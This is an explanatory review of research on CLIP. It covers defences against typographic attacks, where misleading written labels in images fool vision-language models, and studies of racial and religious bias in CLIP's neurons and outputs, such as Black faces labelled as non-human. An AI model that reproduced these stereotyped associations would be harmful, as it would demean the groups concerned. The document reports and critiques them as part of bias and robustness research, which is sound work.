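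Neither method helped much in chat models. Across seven of them, the July method raised average accuracy on questions about labelled images by between 0.01 and 1.73 points. In the November study, switching off random heads worked about as well on the easy and medium questions. One likely reason is that these chat models use all the image patches, so text can reach the language model without going through the class token. Hufe and colleagues had expected their own method to have this limitation.

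### Editing the picture

A defence can also change the image instead of the model. This is the only option for people who use a commercial model over the internet and cannot access its components. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) first compared ways of altering misleading text in 600 images, using two open chat models. The models answered 88.92% of the questions correctly on the clean images and 57.08% with the misleading text. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the text raised accuracy only to 64.64%. Changing or removing the text's meaning raised it to 86.57%.

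QuISE prompts the chat model to identify the pieces of text in the image that might affect its answer. It then makes two copies of the image and replaces that text with different words in each, all unrelated to the question or the picture. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer to the original image.

Across four chat models, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by the attacks, and made wrong 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite the attack. In the same study, Defense-Prefix corrected 39.3% and made wrong 3.2%, but it was tested on an OpenAI CLIP model, so the comparison is rough. QuISE requires several calls to the model for every question.

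### The cost of a model that cannot read

The main objection to removing these heads is that many tasks require reading. Hufe and colleagues tested their edited models on pictures of single words, with lists of possible answers. Accuracy fell by between 8 and 30 percentage points, and the smallest model went from about 56% to 25% on the shorter lists. The researchers accept that such models are unsuitable for tasks that depend on text, and recommend them only where being misled by a label is more dangerous than failing to read one. Skin diagnosis is a plausible example, but a robot that tells salt from sugar by the packet needs to read. The November study did not measure how its method affects reading, and its gate may not help much because useful writing can activate the same heads as a misleading label.

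The Dyslexify paper also tested a simpler defence, a standard text detector that finds the writing in an image and blurs it. This beat Dyslexify on the labelled ImageNet-100 images for all five models, by 10.8 points in one case, and changed ordinary accuracy by less than 0.3 points. The detector has to process every image, whereas Dyslexify edits the model once. But the detector leaves the model unchanged, and users can turn it off when a task requires reading. The test used ordinary computer fonts, and handwriting may be harder to detect.

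QuISE takes the question into account to avoid the trade-off. If someone asks what a sign says, the two edited copies should produce different answers, so QuISE keeps the original answer. This can fail if the model ignores both replacements and gives the same wrong answer for both copies.

Results for chat models suggest that the ability to read text in images and resistance to misleading labels can improve together. Larger LLaVA models were better than smaller ones at both, although Westerhoff and colleagues cite another study that found the opposite relationship. A chat model can use the question to determine whether the writing matters, but a CLIP classifier compares one fixed embedding with every caption. Removing information about the word from that embedding is a much cruder solution because it affects every comparison.

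### What would show which cure is better

Existing results don't show whether improving the training data would work better than editing the model, because models trained on different data often differ in other ways, and most comparisons don't test how well the models read text. A fair test would train two models of the same design on equally large datasets from the same source. One dataset would leave out pairs whose captions repeat words visible in the image, and the other would leave out the same number of pairs at random. Researchers would then switch off the text heads in a copy of the second model and compare all three models on ordinary images, handwritten labels and word recognition.

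Retraining on filtered captions would be the better fix, at least for developers who can afford it, if the resulting model resisted written labels as well as the edited one and read text better. If it resisted labels only because it had become equally bad at reading, there would be little reason to pay for retraining, since switching off heads takes minutes or hours. The same test should include the gate and the text detector, because either might protect the model without permanently reducing its ability to read.

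## What do the neurons show about racial and religious bias?

In its post on the 2021 study, OpenAI singled out three neurons whose associations could demean groups of people. Neuron 1895, a "Middle East" neuron, is associated with terrorism. Neuron 395, an "immigration" neuron, responds to Latin America. Neuron 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compared this with earlier photo-tagging incidents that it considered unacceptable, and Kahn noted that Google's image classifiers had had the same problem.

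The gorilla neuron appears only in the post. The article by Goh and colleagues covers the other two, but it describes neuron 1895 the other way round, as a terrorism neuron that responds to the Middle East. It also mentions a "terrorism/Islam" neuron, which responds to images of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". This is probably neuron 1895 too, but the article doesn't give its number.

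Goh and colleagues classify the terrorism and immigration neurons as "secondarily regional," meaning that they respond mainly to something else but also fire weakly for part of a world map, as a neuron for cold does for the Arctic. A neuron could respond to a patch of a map by accident, so the researchers recommend checking that it fires for the same region on several maps, or for the names of places there.

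### Comparing pictures of words

To check that the link between Islam and terrorism was more than a quirk of one neuron, the team compared words using many neurons at once. They recorded the activations for a picture of each word as a list, then calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of lists:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the lists' lengths as vectors removes the effect of overall activation strength, so the result depends only on the pattern of activations.

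The difficulty is that all pictures of words look alike. Suppose a model had only three neurons, with these invented activations:

| Picture of the word | Writing neuron | Drinks neuron | Household neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tea" | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| "cup" | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| "hammer" | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The cosine similarity is 0.99 for "tea" and "cup" and 0.96 for "tea" and "hammer", so both pairs seem closely related. If the average vector over many words is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves only what is distinctive about each word. The similarity is then 0.71 for "tea" and "cup" and 0 for "tea" and "hammer".

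In CLIP, images of the words "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a raw similarity of about 0.98, which means very little because all the word images share black text and a white background. Goh and colleagues therefore subtracted the average over images of 10,000 English words. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" then had a similarity of 0.52, the highest they observed between "Terrorist" and any word that doesn't contain "terror".

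The ranking is more informative than the number, and it is good evidence that the association extends beyond one neuron. But even if "Muslims" is the nearest word to "Terrorist", many other words could be nearer to "Muslims" than "Terrorist" is. The comparison also uses only printed words, so it doesn't measure how CLIP would classify a photograph of a Muslim.

### Below the strongest activations

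One of Cammarata's activation plots, made with more than 400 images, revealed a connection with race in the Africa neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". (The article calls it the East Africa neuron, although Ghana is in West Africa.) The neuron fires most strongly for flags and country names, but at medium strength it fires mainly for ethnicity.

The researchers suggest that the pattern arises because every picture of a person contains some evidence of ethnicity, which is weak evidence of where the picture comes from. A flag is much stronger evidence but appears far less often. On ordinary photographs of people, the neuron mainly responds to how they look, but someone who checked only the images that activate it most might conclude that it detects national symbols.

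In the plot for the Donald Trump neuron, images related to Black and gay rights consistently produced negative activations, but the sample contained only four such images. The team therefore searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took ten top results for each without looking at the activations. Most of these images produced activations roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero, with rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. at −4 or lower.

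Negative activations become zero at the next step, so later layers receive the same value from this neuron for a rainbow flag as for any other picture that doesn't activate it. The negative activations show some of what CLIP learned to treat as unlike Trump, but they aren't evidence that CLIP handles pictures of civil rights activists badly.

### A warning sign

Goh and colleagues wrote that neurons for sensitive topics don't necessarily make a network prejudiced, and that some might even help. For example, CLIP has a "toxic" neuron for hate speech and sexual content, which could help it match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. But they still regarded the neurons as a warning sign of possible biases, including ones nobody had thought to test for.

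Goh was more direct in conversation with Kahn, saying, "I think you definitely see a lot of stereotyping in the model." The study offers some support for this beyond the three neurons. The team calculated which image neurons contribute to sentences about feelings, and found that a neuron for Asian culture contributed to "pressured" and one for LGBT symbols to "accepted". These weights are approximate, but they connect neurons to captions, so they are closer to evidence of biased output than the images that activate a neuron most strongly are.

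### Counting the answers instead

Another way to look for bias is to count a model's mistakes instead of examining its neurons. In the original CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a set of faces balanced by race, gender and age. The options were 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

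| FairFace category | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave Black faces a non-human label almost twice as often as faces of any other group. It also gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men's faces and 9.8% of women's. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), which later papers often cite for these results, reports the same experiment.

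The non-human figures fit neuron 1257, although neither OpenAI study switched the neuron off to see whether the errors would stop. The crime figures fit neuron 1895 less well, since White and Indian faces received those labels more often than Middle Eastern ones. However, "terrorist" was not an available label, and a cropped face shows little of the clothing, writing or buildings that region neurons also respond to. A later audit by Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, tested 374 words, including "terrorist". According to a summary in *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025), a search for that word returned a demographically skewed set of images.

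Output tests are also limited, because their results depend on the labels available. CLIP put 35.0% of children aged three to nine in a crime-related or non-human class. When Radford and colleagues added "child" to the options, this fell to 4.3%. The rate for people in their twenties fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%. Much of the apparent bias against children therefore came from the lack of a suitable label. A missing label is a weaker explanation for the racial differences, because every face already had a label for its race and gender.

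### Is the training data to blame?

Some critics blame how developers collect their data. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and found explicit images and text involving rape and pornography, along with racist slurs and malign stereotypes. OpenAI had not published CLIP's training data, so outsiders could not check it in the same way. The developers of LAION-400M had also used CLIP to filter their data by how well captions matched pictures, so CLIP influenced what the collection contained.

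Birhane and others then tested whether training on a larger dataset increases bias. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared a model trained on LAION-400M with one trained on LAION-2B-en, which is about five times as large. Each model classified 597 portraits using eight labels, including "human being" and "criminal". The share of Black men whose top label was "criminal" rose from 14% to 77.4%, and the share of Black women from 21.2% to 41.3%. The average probability of "criminal" for Black men also rose, from 0.22 to 0.65, so the increase isn't just an effect of counting top labels. But the two datasets may differ in content as well as size.

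Later audits tried to separate these factors. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), studied 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They found that the choice of dataset predicted bias better than dataset size, model size or model design. Al Sahili and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with LAION-trained ones of the same sizes and also concluded that the source of the data mattered most. Their paper is unreliable on the details, however. For example, the abstract says that LAION data improved gender fairness, but the results section describes the LAION models as more gender-biased. Together, the two studies support the critics' complaint about data collection more clearly than their complaint about scale.

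Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence of what such data contain in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in the pictures, then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Compared with their share of the whole dataset, people perceived as Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often in pictures with these captions (+206%). People perceived as Black appeared 51% more often, while those perceived as White and those perceived as East Asian each appeared 22% less often.

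A model trained on such captions could plausibly learn to connect the Middle East with violence. The figures need some care, though, because a caption describes a whole picture, and the person in it may be a victim, a police officer or a reporter. Perceived race is also uncertain, and two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier.

The same study tested whether such patterns carry over into models. For more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", the researchers compared how often the word accompanied pictures of women with how strongly a trained CLIP model associated it with women. A linear fit explained roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in the model's gender bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White. It is therefore plausible that captions cause CLIP's racial associations,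 but this link is much less well measured than the one for gender. Caption counts also aren't a simple guide to a model's errors. White people were under-represented in LAION's crime captions, yet OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on different data, gave them crime-related labels most often.

### Switching off the parts responsible

If a neuron's association affects the output, altering the neuron should change the output. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, tried something similar, but altered features instead of neurons. Because a single CLIP neuron often responds to several things, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active in at least 90% of one group's examples but in less than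 90% of every other group's, then set the strongest such feature for each group to zero.

To measure the effect, they had CLIP search a set of faces using neutral descriptions, such as the name of an occupation, and scored how uneven the gender mix was among the top 1,000 results, with zero meaning an even mix. For occupations, one CLIP model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.5 when they altered the image side, and to 16.2 when they altered the text side. In a larger model, altering the image side worked better, lowering the score from 31.5 to 20.4, compared with 27.6 for the text side. The text side evidently contributes to bias in a search too, not just the image neurons that OpenAI studied. A method that acted on CLIP's original neurons lowered the larger model's score for occupations to 23.5, but raised its score for activities from 23.2 to 26.0.

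Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, looked at attention heads, as Dyslexify had done for written labels. Their LAION-trained model misclassified 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. They replaced the output of each of four heads with its average, which removed the information those heads carried about the particular image. Their measure of how strongly errors depended on gender, which runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.381 to 0.362. Accuracy rose by 0.42%, and replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers did not have this effect.

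This evidence is causal, but the effect is small, and the team had used the same bias score to choose its selection thresholds. Age bias was harder to locate. The team also found that neutralising a head could shift errors to another group instead of removing them. In *Pruning the Paradox* (2025), suppressing the heads that carried the clearest concepts cut measured bias by more than half in some models, but the models also became worse at their ordinary tasks.

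Social bias seems to be spread more widely through the network than the heads that read text. The gender results make OpenAI's three neurons plausible causes of biased output, but these experiments did not test those neurons.

### Would a few extra examples be enough?

Ilya Sutskever told Kahn that identifying biases was a first step towards correcting them. He thought developers could correct a bias with a relatively small number of extra training examples designed to break the inappropriate correlation. For neuron 1257, these might be varied photographs of dark-skinned people with ordinary captions.

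*CLIP the Bias* (2024) is the closest large test of this idea. It distinguishes representation bias (how often a group appears in the data) from association bias (what the group appears with). Fine-tuning on balanced data worked well against representation bias but less well against association bias, the kind Sutskever hoped to fix. Balancing also tended to improve classification but sometimes made image search worse, although better data and model design reduced that decline.

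OpenAI had been less optimistic than Sutskever, predicting in its post that the associations would probably survive fine-tuning. Earlier research reviewed in *From Global to Local* (2025) suggests that whether they survive depends on the fine-tuning data. In one study of vision models, bias from the original training affected later behaviour only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or themselves biased. A remedy that relies on a small number of examples might therefore not remove the bias.

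The design of the examples may matter as much as their number. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2024) used counterfactual examples, in which the person's race or gender changes while the rest of the picture stays much the same. These target a correlation more precisely than extra photographs of an under-represented group would. Sutskever also had a narrower repair in mind than rebalancing a whole dataset, and breaking one specific correlation may be easier.

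Anyone who tries to reduce one bias in a model should test for others afterwards, because they can get worse. Al Sahili and colleagues applied three existing debiasing methods, which adjust the text side of a model without retraining the rest, and none removed the bias. In one LAION-trained model, a method reduced the gender gap in crime-related labels from 2.18 to 0.12, where zero means equal rates, but the racial gap grew from 2.76 to 4.31.
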